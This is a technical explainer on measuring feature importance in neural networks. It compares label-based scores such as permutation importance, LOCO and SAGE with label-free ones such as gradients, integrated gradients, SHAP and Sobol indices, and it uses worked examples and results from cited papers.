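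The label is "dog", so the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of "dog". The loss is 0.69 with no features, 1.61 with the ears, 0.22 with the muzzle and 0.69 with both. Adding the ears first raises the loss by 0.92, and adding them after the muzzle raises it by 0.47. The ears' LossSHAP value is the average of these two increases with the sign reversed, −0.69, and the muzzle's is +0.69. The ears have the higher SHAP value because they make the network more confident in "cat", but that answer is wrong, so they have the lower LossSHAP value. If the photograph showed a cat with the same ears and muzzle, the SHAP values would stay the same and both LossSHAP values would change sign.

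### Twenty-five explanations of the same digit

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues trained a 14-layer network on MNIST and explained its loss on individual digits. They combined five ways of removing pixels with five ways of summarising the results, which gave 25 methods. Only two of these, LossSHAP and CXPlain, already existed. CXPlain replaces one feature at a time with zero.

For an image of a 4, the empty space at the top should matter because a closed top would make it a 9. Methods that removed pixels by setting them to zero could not show this, since the empty pixels were already zero. Replacing pixels with unrelated random values often gave noisy maps. The clearest map came from combining Shapley values with a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the first when some pixels are hidden. This combination is close to LossSHAP. The map highlighted the areas that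 distinguish a 4 from an 8 or a 9, and an unusual curve on the left of the digit appeared to make the network's answer worse.

A clear map can still be wrong, so Covert and colleagues also ran a numerical test on 100 digits. They hid pixels from the highest ranked to the lowest and measured the average loss as they did so. A good ranking should make the loss rise quickly. The table gives the results for two of the methods, both using Shapley values, with three ways of hiding pixels during the test. Higher scores are better.

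| How the test hid pixels | Scores computed with zeros | Scores computed with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Using the surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| Using a network trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 |

Each method did best when the test hid pixels the same way it did. The test in the last row does not match either method exactly, and the surrogate did clearly better on it. But Covert and colleagues caution that this test still favours methods that take the remaining pixels into account when removing others, and that it measures how informative the pixels are rather than how the original network uses them.

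### The choice of loss

Changing the loss function can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose a network predicts the length of hospital stays perfectly. Shuffling feature A makes the prediction wrong by ten days for one patient in 20, and shuffling feature B makes it wrong by one day for every patient. Under mean absolute error, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1, but under mean squared error, A scores 5 and B still scores 1. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether a few large errors are worse than many small ones.

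The scikit-learn manual shows a milder case with a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. Its code shuffles each feature 30 times and lists those whose average importance score is more than two standard deviations above zero. The list is a blood measurement called s5, body mass index, blood pressure and sex when importance is measured by the share of variance explained. Sex drops off the list when importance is measured by average percentage error, and the rest keep their order. Squared error gives the same four features as the share of variance because the share is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the labels.

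The choice of performance measure can matter more when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a network that never detects it is still 99% accurate, so plain accuracy would give little importance to a feature essential for detecting the disease.

### How many shuffles and how many labels

A permutation score varies by chance for two reasons: the shuffle may be unusual, and so may the labelled examples. The hospital network shows how the two combine. With a reasonably large random sample of $n$ patients and $R$ shuffles, the variance of surgery's score is approximately

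$$\frac{1}{n}\left(36 + \frac{360}{R}\right).$$

The 360 comes from the random surgery value each patient receives in a shuffle. The 36 comes from differences between patients, since the squared error, averaged over all shuffles, rises by 12 for some and by 24 for others. With 100 patients, the standard error is about 2.0 after one shuffle and 0.85 after ten, and it never falls below 0.6 however many shuffles are run. With 10,000 patients, it is about 0.2 after a single shuffle.

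Pinterest shuffles each feature only once because, as Arun and colleagues note, one shuffle already gives the right score on average, and the computing time for repeats could go towards more examples instead. They show that for AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, the variance due to shuffling shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. The argument applies only to models that score each example separately, and it helps much less when only 100 labels are available.

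*One Permutation Is All You Need* (Dorador, 2025) proposes replacing the random shuffles with a single fixed one. The procedure sorts the examples by the feature's value, then gives each example the value of the one half the dataset further along, wrapping around at the end. This moves every value as far as possible in the ranking, and the score is the same on every run.

The fixed shuffle removes one source of chance but can bias the score. Half the hospital's patients have major surgery, so the fixed shuffle gives every patient the opposite value. Surgery then always scores 36, twice its average over random shuffles. For a yes-or-no feature where only one patient in ten is a "yes", the fixed shuffle changes 20% of the values and a random one changes 18% on average, so the fixed shuffle barely inflates the score. It can therefore raise the scores of common features relative to rare ones.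 Dorador proves that the fixed shuffle is more accurate only if the bias it adds is small enough compared with the noise it removes.

Dorador tested the method in 192 simulated settings. For linear regression, its scores had an average correlation of 0.953 with the true scores, compared with 0.910 for ten random shuffles, and it took about a quarter of the time. But the method also measures the change in predictions instead of the rise in error, which makes it label-free, so the comparison changes two things at once. Going from one random shuffle to ten raised the correlation only from 0.900 to 0.910, so noise from shuffling explains little of the gap. Much of the gap may come from dropping the labels, especially since the true scores described what the model relied on.

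The plus-or-minus figures that software prints can also mislead. In the scikit-learn example, s5 scores 0.204 ± 0.050, but the 0.050 covers only the variation between shuffles of the same patients. To include the variation between patients, an analyst can record the rise in loss for each patient and divide the standard deviation of these rises by the square root of the number of patients. *xplainfi* offers tests based on these individual rises. For conclusions about a training procedure rather than one network, it repeats the training on different parts of the data and widens the intervals, because the overlapping training sets make the results look more consistent than they are.

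Testing many features leads to more false discoveries. At the usual 5% level, about five of 100 useless features would appear important, so *xplainfi* recommends standard corrections for multiple tests. Ewald and colleagues describe another check, called PIMP, which shuffles the labels, retrains the model and computes the importance scores again. Repeating this many times shows how high a feature can score by chance, but it requires retraining the model each time.

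### Two rankings of the same bike-rental data

Ewald and colleagues give an example of two label-based methods that disagree. A data scientist wants to predict how many bikes a rental scheme rents out each day and to learn what drives demand. Her data cover 731 days and 12 features, including temperature, season, humidity and wind speed. She trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and it explains 90% of the variance in the test data. She then computes permutation importance and LOCO, using squared error for both.

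Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the six most important features, but they rank them differently. They use the same labels and loss, so the main difference is how they remove a feature. Permutation importance shuffles the temperature values and keeps the same forest, which still uses those values to make its predictions. LOCO trains a new forest without the temperature, and that forest can use the season more, since it carries some of the same information.

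Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features with high LOCO scores, including temperature, season and wind speed, contain information about rentals that the other features lack. The top features by permutation importance may share their information with other features, or may not be associated with rentals at all. The conclusion about LOCO assumes that both forests are close to the best possible models. With only 731 days of data, some of the smaller differences in rank could also be due to sampling error.

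## Measuring importance from inputs alone

Among label-free scores, gradients show how the output responds to small changes around one input. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP compare a prediction with a baseline and divide the difference among the features. Sobol indices and Shapley effects describe how much the output varies across a dataset.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient of the target output, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features, so even a photograph with a million pixels takes little compute to explain. Saliency maps usually show the size of the gradient at each pixel and drop its sign.

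The hospital network, which predicts 3 · surgery + ward, has a gradient of 3 for surgery and 1 for ward. These numbers are the same for every patient, so they don't show whether surgery lengthened or shortened a particular patient's predicted stay. Gradients also depend on units. Recording age in months instead of years divides the gradient for age by 12, even if every prediction stays the same.

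In deep networks, gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs, which makes saliency maps noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, but only if the analyst keeps the gradients' signs. A cleaner map isn't always better. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized.

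### Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation

Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, gives a score that varies from patient to patient. For minor surgery in ward A, surgery scores −3 and ward scores 1, which add up to the prediction of −2. Units no longer matter, because measuring age in months instead of years makes the value 12 times larger and the gradient 12 times smaller. But for curved functions, the scores may not add up to the output. If the output is $x^2$ and $x$ is 2, the score is 8 but the output is 4.

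Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule gives unit $i$ in the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. A unit with relevance 8 that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes back 6 and 2. Other rules add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, or give positive and negative contributions different weights.

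Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative values into zero and leave positive values unchanged. In these networks, the basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input, as Koenen and Wright (2024) note in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*.

### Saturation

All of these scores can miss a feature when the output has stopped responding to it. Take the output

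$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$$

at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Either input alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are 0. Setting one input to 0 still leaves a sum of 1, so removing a single feature also gives both a score of 0. Yet the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and nothing else has changed.

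Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. Their sum is below 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half, so each gradient is 1 up to that point and 0 after it. Each input therefore scores 0.5.

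The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line is the sum of the features' contributions, so integrating those contributions gives the total change. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), reaches the same answer without following a path. It compares each neuron's value with its value at the baseline. Here the sum rises by 2 and the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT's "rescale" rule assigns the sum a multiplier of 0.5. Each input rises by 1, so each scores 0.5. Another rule, "reveal-cancel", treats positive and negative contributions separately, which can expose features whose effects cancel.

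Shapley values also give 0.5 to each input. Whichever input comes first raises the output by 1, and the other then adds nothing.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (rescale) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The zeros correctly show that losing either input alone would not change the output, but they are misleading about where the output came from. Anyone who dropped both inputs because of them would lose the whole output.

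*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that DeepLIFT and LRP may give different scores for two networks that compute the same function through different internal units. Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid this weakness.

### Estimating SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only feature scores that meet three conditions. The scores plus the prediction with no features must equal the full prediction. A missing feature must score zero. If the network changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the prediction as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. The proof assumes a prediction is already given for every set of features, so it doesn't establish how to remove a feature.

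Kernel SHAP, the usual way of estimating the values, treats the network as a black box:

1. Choose random sets of features to keep.
2. For each set, fill in the other features with values from other examples and average the network's predictions.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these averages from which features are present.
4. Read each feature's SHAP value from its coefficient.

The fit gives more weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With four features, a set of one or three counts twice as much as a set of two. If the fit includes every possible set, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

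Methods designed for neural networks are faster. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, and DeepSHAP does the same with DeepLIFT, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes. Both divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, but only approximate SHAP values. For the output $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

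### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even when the network, the input and the method stay the same. For a hospital patient who had major surgery in ward A, a baseline of zero for both features gives surgery a score of 3 and ward a score of 1. If the baseline is instead a patient who had major surgery in ward B, surgery scores 0 and ward scores 2. The second comparison explains why the network predicts different stays for two patients who had the same surgery.

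Interactions between features make the baseline harder to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute 0.5 to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), they attribute the full value of 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs from the baseline.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the baseline for photographs and a vector of zeros for text, and notes that a baseline can usually be chosen so that the network's prediction for it is close to zero. But a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even if the network recognises an animal by its black fur. An average image avoids this problem, but the average of a large collection of photographs is a uniform grey that looks like none of them. Using many real examples as baselines and averaging the resulting attributions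 keeps the baselines realistic but takes more computation.

SHAP also requires this choice, because the examples that supply replacement values serve as the baseline. If those examples all come from patients who had major surgery, surgery scores 0 for every patient who had it.

### How well the scores match known effects

Koenen and Wright tested these methods on artificial data with known effects. They divided the methods into four groups:

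- gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity;
- gradient times input and LRP, which have a built-in reference point, usually zero;
- integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which let the analyst choose a baseline;
- DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which average over many baselines.

In one demonstration, the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ averaged 2. The gradient for $X_2$ was close to 1 for every example. The scores for $X_2$ from gradient times input varied around 2, because that method compares $X_2$ with zero. Its scores from DeepSHAP and expected gradients varied around 0.

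For the main experiments, Koenen and Wright generated outcomes by summing the separate effects of 12 features, and repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its scores and its true effects across 1,000 test examples. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP approximations did consistently well with suitable baselines. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but was unreliable on non-linear ones. Plain gradients did little better than guessing for continuous features, and for yes-or-no features their correlation with the true effects was often strongly negative.

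Methods that use a zero baseline worked best when Koenen and Wright shifted each continuous feature to a mean of zero and scaled it to a standard deviation of one. Without the shift, zero was no longer a typical value and the scores got worse, especially for complicated effects. Using each feature's mean as the baseline largely solved the problem for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

Koenen and Wright also gave the features weak, medium and strong effects. The correlations rose with the strength of the effect, and the SHAP approximations were usually the best at detecting weak and medium effects. Some of the errors on weak effects probably came from the networks, which have more trouble learning an effect that is small relative to the noise.

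Gradients did much better on a different task. Koenen and Wright generated data with 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those ten had the largest scores in each example. For linear effects and categorical features, plain gradients separated the ten relevant features from the rest almost perfectly. For non-linear effects, plain gradients did very well when training data were scarce, but the reveal-cancel version of DeepSHAP outperformed them when there were more data. Methods that use a single baseline were clearly worse.

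A linear effect shows how the same score can fail one test and pass the other. If a feature contributes $2x$, its gradient is 2 for every example, so the gradient can't track how the contribution changes with $x$. But it does distinguish the feature from an unused one, whose gradient is 0. Integrated gradients track the contribution correctly, but they give an important feature a score near zero whenever its value is close to the baseline.

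Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Their design favours this conclusion, because the data had no correlated features or interactions. For a network that adds up a separate effect $f_i(x_i)$ for each feature, integrated gradients give feature $i$ a score of $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$, and SHAP gives it $f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$. For each feature, the two scores differ by a constant, which doesn't affect their correlation across examples but can change how the features rank in a particular example. The methods might agree less on data with interactions, although Koenen and Wright found high correlations between most of them on COMPAS, a real dataset on criminal defendants.

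### Gradients on images

The good result for gradients doesn't hold for all data. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one containing a handwritten digit and the other a meaningless pattern. The digit determined the class and appeared at random in the top or bottom half. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs highlighted only the digit.

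Shah and colleagues call this problem feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in a simple type of network on a simplified version of the data. But in Koenen and Wright's tables, the same ten columns mattered in every row, so leakage from other rows could not highlight the wrong columns. Gradients may therefore be good for finding which columns of a table a network uses but poor for finding which part of a particular photograph it uses.

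### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Engineers developed global label-free scores to find out which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in a simulation's output. The same formulas work for a neural network. The first-order Sobol index is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},$$

which is the share of the output's variance that knowing feature $i$ alone would remove, on average. The total Sobol index is

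$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},$$

which is the share that would remain if every feature except $i$ were known.

In the hospital example, the first-order and total indices are both 0.9 for surgery and 0.1 for ward, because the features are independent and the network adds their effects. In the exclusive-or example, each coin affects the output only in combination with the other, so its first-order index is 0 and its total index is 1. The first-order indices add up to 0 and the total indices to 2, so neither set divides the variance into shares.

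Shapley effects, divided by the output's variance, always add up to 1. In the coin example, each coin gets 0.5. When features are independent, a Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total indices, because it splits each interaction equally among the features involved. For the best possible network under squared error, Shapley effects have the same values as SAGE.

Importance is harder to measure when features are correlated. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) considers a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both features follow a bell curve. The table gives the scores for this model at a correlation of 0.8 and for the coins.

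| Model | Feature | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | either coin | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output is $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Output is $x_1$ | $x_2$ (unused) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |

As with SHAP under correlated draws, the unused feature gets credit, here for almost a third of the variance. Only the total index correctly gives it zero. But if $x_2$ were a perfect copy of $x_1$, both total indices would be 0, although $x_1$ determines the output completely. The Shapley effects would be 0.5 each.

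A feature's Shapley effect can lie outside the range between its two Sobol indices. For the output $x_1 + x_2x_3$, where each feature has a variance of 1 and $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of about 0.71, both Sobol indices of $x_3$ are 0.25 and its Shapley effect is 0.29.

Estimating Shapley effects takes many runs of the model. One algorithm draws random orders of the features and, as it adds features to a set in each order, estimates how much the output varies when only the features in that set change. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 runs for a test function with three inputs. That many runs is feasible for a small network but not for a slow engineering simulation, so they also tried a fast statistical model that approximates the simulation. The estimated effects were accurate when this model was fitted to 200 runs, but accuracy fell quickly with fewer.

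Prediction-change importance is a global score that takes less computation. The analyst shuffles one feature's values across the examples and averages the squared change in the network's output. If the features are independent, the result is twice the total index multiplied by the output's variance. In the hospital example, surgery scores 18 and ward scores 2. Permutation importance, which uses the labels, also gives surgery 18 but gives ward 0.

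### Turning local scores into global ones

Different ways of averaging local scores can rank features in a different global order. Suppose the hospital network also has a feature for intensive care, which adds 30 days to the prediction for one patient in 100, independently of surgery and ward. Its SHAP value is 29.7 for those patients and −0.3 for everyone else. The table gives three global summaries of the SHAP values. For mean rank, the feature with the largest score for a patient has rank 1, so a lower mean rank indicates a more important feature.

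| Feature | Mean absolute value | Mean square | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 3 | 9 | 1.01 |
| Ward | 1 | 1 | 2.01 |
| Intensive care | 0.59 | 8.91 | 2.98 |

Intensive care is the least important feature by mean absolute value but nearly ties for first by mean square, which here equals the Shapley effect before dividing by the variance. Mean rank obscures its importance the most because ranking discards the size of each score, but this also prevents a few extreme scores from dominating the result.

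All three summaries lose the direction of an effect. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the mean absolute value alongside a measure that averages the signed scores before taking the absolute value:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |\phi_i^{(k)}| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \phi_i^{(k)}\right|,$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is feature $i$'s score for example $k$. The formula on the right favours features that consistently push the output the same way. It is useless for SHAP values of independent features, which average to zero for every feature, but it can work for scores with a fixed baseline.

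The lost direction can matter in practice. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared local and averaged SHAP scores for features inside a language model, using 100 sentences. Local scores better predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output. Their apparent advantage in predicting the size of the effect disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that the usual SHAP ranking also leaves out how uncertain and how stable the scores are.

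A network can use a feature whose mean absolute SHAP value is zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives examples where a feature's SHAP values with independent draws are zero for all real data, yet the output clearly depends on the feature.

For example, suppose a small hospital has four rooms with the same number of patients in each. Rooms 1 and 2 are in ward A, and rooms 3 and 4 are in ward B. For real patients, a network outputs −1 for odd rooms and +1 for even rooms. For impossible combinations, such as room 1 in ward B, it outputs +3 for odd rooms and −3 for even rooms.

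For a patient in room 1 of ward A, the average output with neither feature known is 0. With only the room known, SHAP averages the outputs for the two wards, −1 and +3, and gets 1. With only the ward known, the average over the four rooms is 0, and with both known, the output is −1. Adding the room first therefore raises the output by 1, and adding it after the ward lowers it by 1, so the room's SHAP value, the average of these two changes, is 0. The room's SHAP value is 0 for every real patient. The ward's mean absolute SHAP value is 1, although knowing only the ward doesn't help predict the output for a real patient.

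Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. Shuffling adds the impossible combinations, which raises the room's score in the example from 0 to 1. They prove that a score of zero across all the shuffled combinations means the output doesn't depend on the feature within them. They also show that a small score limits how much the feature can matter, even when Kernel SHAP estimates the values poorly. An auditor looking for a forbidden input would be wise to shuffle the columns, because a dishonest developer could design a network's behaviour on impossible inputs to hide the forbidden input's effect.

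### Networks whose outputs have no names

For an encoder, a network whose output numbers have no individual meaning, Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the inner product of two representations, as described earlier. This is equivalent to explaining each number in the representation separately and weighting its scores by its value for the original input.

For example, suppose an encoder turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2, x_2)$. The input (1, 1) has the representation (2, 1), so the function to explain is

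$$2(\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2) + \tilde{x}_2 = 2\tilde{x}_1 + 3\tilde{x}_2.$$

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 3, which add up to 5, the squared length of the representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a general version of this for any method that has completeness and is linear, where linear means that the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of their scores. Rotating the representation doesn't change the scores, which is useful because the individual numbers in the representation have no meaning.

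The weighting can also miss features that matter. If a feature's only effect is to keep one of the numbers in the representation at zero, that number has no weight, so the feature's importance score is zero, even though removing the feature might change the representation a lot.

Training an encoder so that each number represents something different may not make the numbers easier to explain one by one. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested networks designed for this separation and found that strengthening it didn't seem to make the numbers' saliency maps easier to interpret.

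### Attributing generated text to a prompt

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An analyst therefore has to decide which output to explain and which inputs can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" help the model predict it, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black".

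Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a small language model's answers to 120 questions. The answer tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Another 10% went to the system prompt, which contains general instructions, and the rest went to formatting tokens. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen kept the earlier answer tokens fixed and assigned attribution only to the prompt, the ranking of prompt tokens correlated with the original ranking at only 0.63.

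Importance rankings also depend on which of the model's outputs is explained. A model first gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, then turns these scores into probabilities. Nguyen explained the same tokens using their logits, probabilities and log probabilities, and the correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. A token's probability falls when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same.

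To explain a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. This is label-free because $y$ is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong.

Other language models start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token at each step, using a masked prompt as the baseline and keeping the text generated so far. A positive score means that the token pushes the model towards its answer at that step.

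Many applications give a model several documents and must identify which ones it used. The simplest method removes each document in turn and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This takes a separate run for every document. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate all the scores. ContextCite instead removes random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results.

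These methods show a form of saturation when the model has already learned what is in a document. A passage that supports the answer can score almost zero because the model would give that answer without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared rankings of passages before and after training models on some of the information in those passages. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, where 1 means identical rankings.

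In the earlier saturation example, Shapley values solved the problem by also considering what happens when both inputs are missing. They can't do that here, because an analyst can remove the documents but not the model's memory. If the answer is just as likely without the documents, any method that satisfies completeness must give them scores that add up to zero.

Trinh and colleagues regard the low scores as a failure because a system might discard a document that a reader needs to check the answer. They are right for that purpose, but a low score is accurate as a measure of whether the model's answer depended on having the document.

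## When the two kinds of score must agree, and how far apart they can be

In the hospital example, surgery scores 18 on both permutation importance and prediction-change importance, but ward scores 0 on the first and 2 on the second. Both measures use the same network and the same shuffles, so the difference must come from the labels. A little algebra shows what the labels add and when they add nothing.

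### Where the labels enter permutation importance

Let $f(X)$ be the network's output for an example and $f(X')$ its output after shuffling one feature. Write $D = f(X) - f(X')$ for the change in output and $r = Y - f(X)$ for the residual, which is the label minus the prediction. After shuffling, the network misses the label by

$$Y - f(X') = r + D.$$

The squared error is therefore $r^2 + 2rD + D^2$. Before shuffling it was $r^2$. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over examples and shuffles gives

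$$\text{permutation importance} = \mathbb{E}[D^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[rD].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[D^2]$ is prediction-change importance, and it contains no labels. Labels enter only through the residual term, $2\,\mathbb{E}[rD]$, which is negative when the feature moves predictions too far and positive when it doesn't move them far enough.

In the hospital example, the network's only error is the false shift, so each patient's residual is the negative of their ward value. The average product of the residual and the change in output is −1, so ward's permutation importance is 2 + 2(−1) = 0. The residuals are unrelated to surgery, so surgery's residual term is zero and its two scores match.

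The residual term is zero for every feature if the network outputs the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, which is the average label among all cases with the same inputs. The residuals then average to zero for any given input. The shuffle does not use the labels, so $D$ depends only on inputs, and its product with the residuals also averages to zero. The conditional mean is the best possible prediction under squared error, so the two scores must agree for an ideal network.

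Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) proved a version of this result in *MDA for random forests*. As the training set grows and the forest approaches the conditional mean $m$, permutation importance on held-out data approaches $\mathbb{E}[(m(X) - m(X'))^2]$, which contains no label. If the features are independent, this limit is twice the variance that the total Sobol index measures. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025) show in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* that if $m$ is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, the limit is twice the variance of the feature's own effect.

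The same algebra holds if $D$ is the change from an operation other than shuffling, such as drawing a replacement value conditional on the other features, setting the feature to zero, or switching to a network trained without it. Conditional permutation importance and LOCO therefore also have label-free counterparts, although the one for LOCO still needs labels to train the extra network.

### SAGE and Shapley effects

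The same argument works for a set of available features $S$. The prediction from those features misses the label by $r + (f(X) - F(X_S))$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - F(X_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,(f(X) - F(X_S))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - F(X_S))^2\big].$$

If the network outputs the conditional mean, the middle term is zero. The term $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ is the same for every set, so it cancels when a feature is added. The remaining term is the quantity that Shapley effects use, so with conditional removal, each feature's SAGE value equals its Shapley effect.

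Covert and colleagues prove this equality and call it the only case in which the two coincide, which is slightly too strong, because the scores can also agree when the network is far from the conditional mean. Suppose the label is $2x_1 + 3x_3$, the features are independent and the network computes $2x_1$. The residual, $3x_3$, is unrelated to anything the network uses, so both methods give $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_3$ a score of 0. Close agreement between the two kinds of score is therefore no evidence that a network has found all the useful features.

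Real networks only approximate the conditional mean. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, state that as a network approaches the conditional mean, its SAGE values approach the Shapley effects of the conditional mean. They divide the remaining discrepancy into model error, which comes from the network, and estimation error, which comes from a finite evaluation sample and approximate computation. More evaluation data reduces only the estimation error.

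You can't always tell from a method's name whether it uses labels. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defines a "conditional SAGE importance" that compares the network's reduced predictions with its full output. By the definitions used here, that is a Shapley effect, and it can't be negative.

Most software computes SAGE with independent draws instead of conditional ones. For an ideal network, the middle term is still zero, so replacing the labels with the network's outputs doesn't change the scores, and they still add up to the variance of the output. But independent draws change the value assigned to each set of features, so a feature's score can differ from its Shapley effect. Some contributions can also be negative, even when the network's outputs replace the labels. In the linear model that contained $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, with $x_2$ nearly a copy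 of $x_1$, Ewald and colleagues found that adding either feature on its own made predictions worse, because independent draws broke the cancellation between the two terms.

### Classifiers

A similar result holds under cross-entropy. Let $f_k(X)$ be the network's probability for class $k$ and $p_k(X)$ the true probability given the inputs. Shuffling a feature raises the average loss by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k p_k(X)\,\ln\frac{f_k(X)}{f_k(X')}\right].$$

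If the network outputs the true probabilities, $f_k$ can replace $p_k$. The expression becomes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the shuffled output to the original one, which is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It can be computed without labels. For any other network, the difference between the two scores is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \big(p_k(X) - f_k(X)\big)\ln\frac{f_k(X)}{f_k(X')}\right],$$

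which again multiplies the network's errors by the changes in its output.

SAGE scores computed with and without labels also agree when the network outputs the true probabilities. Covert and colleagues show that each gain in the SAGE calculation is then a conditional mutual information, which is the amount by which learning the feature reduces uncertainty about the label, given the features already known. The divergence between the network's full and reduced predictions gives the same values without labels.

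### Agreement between counterparts is limited

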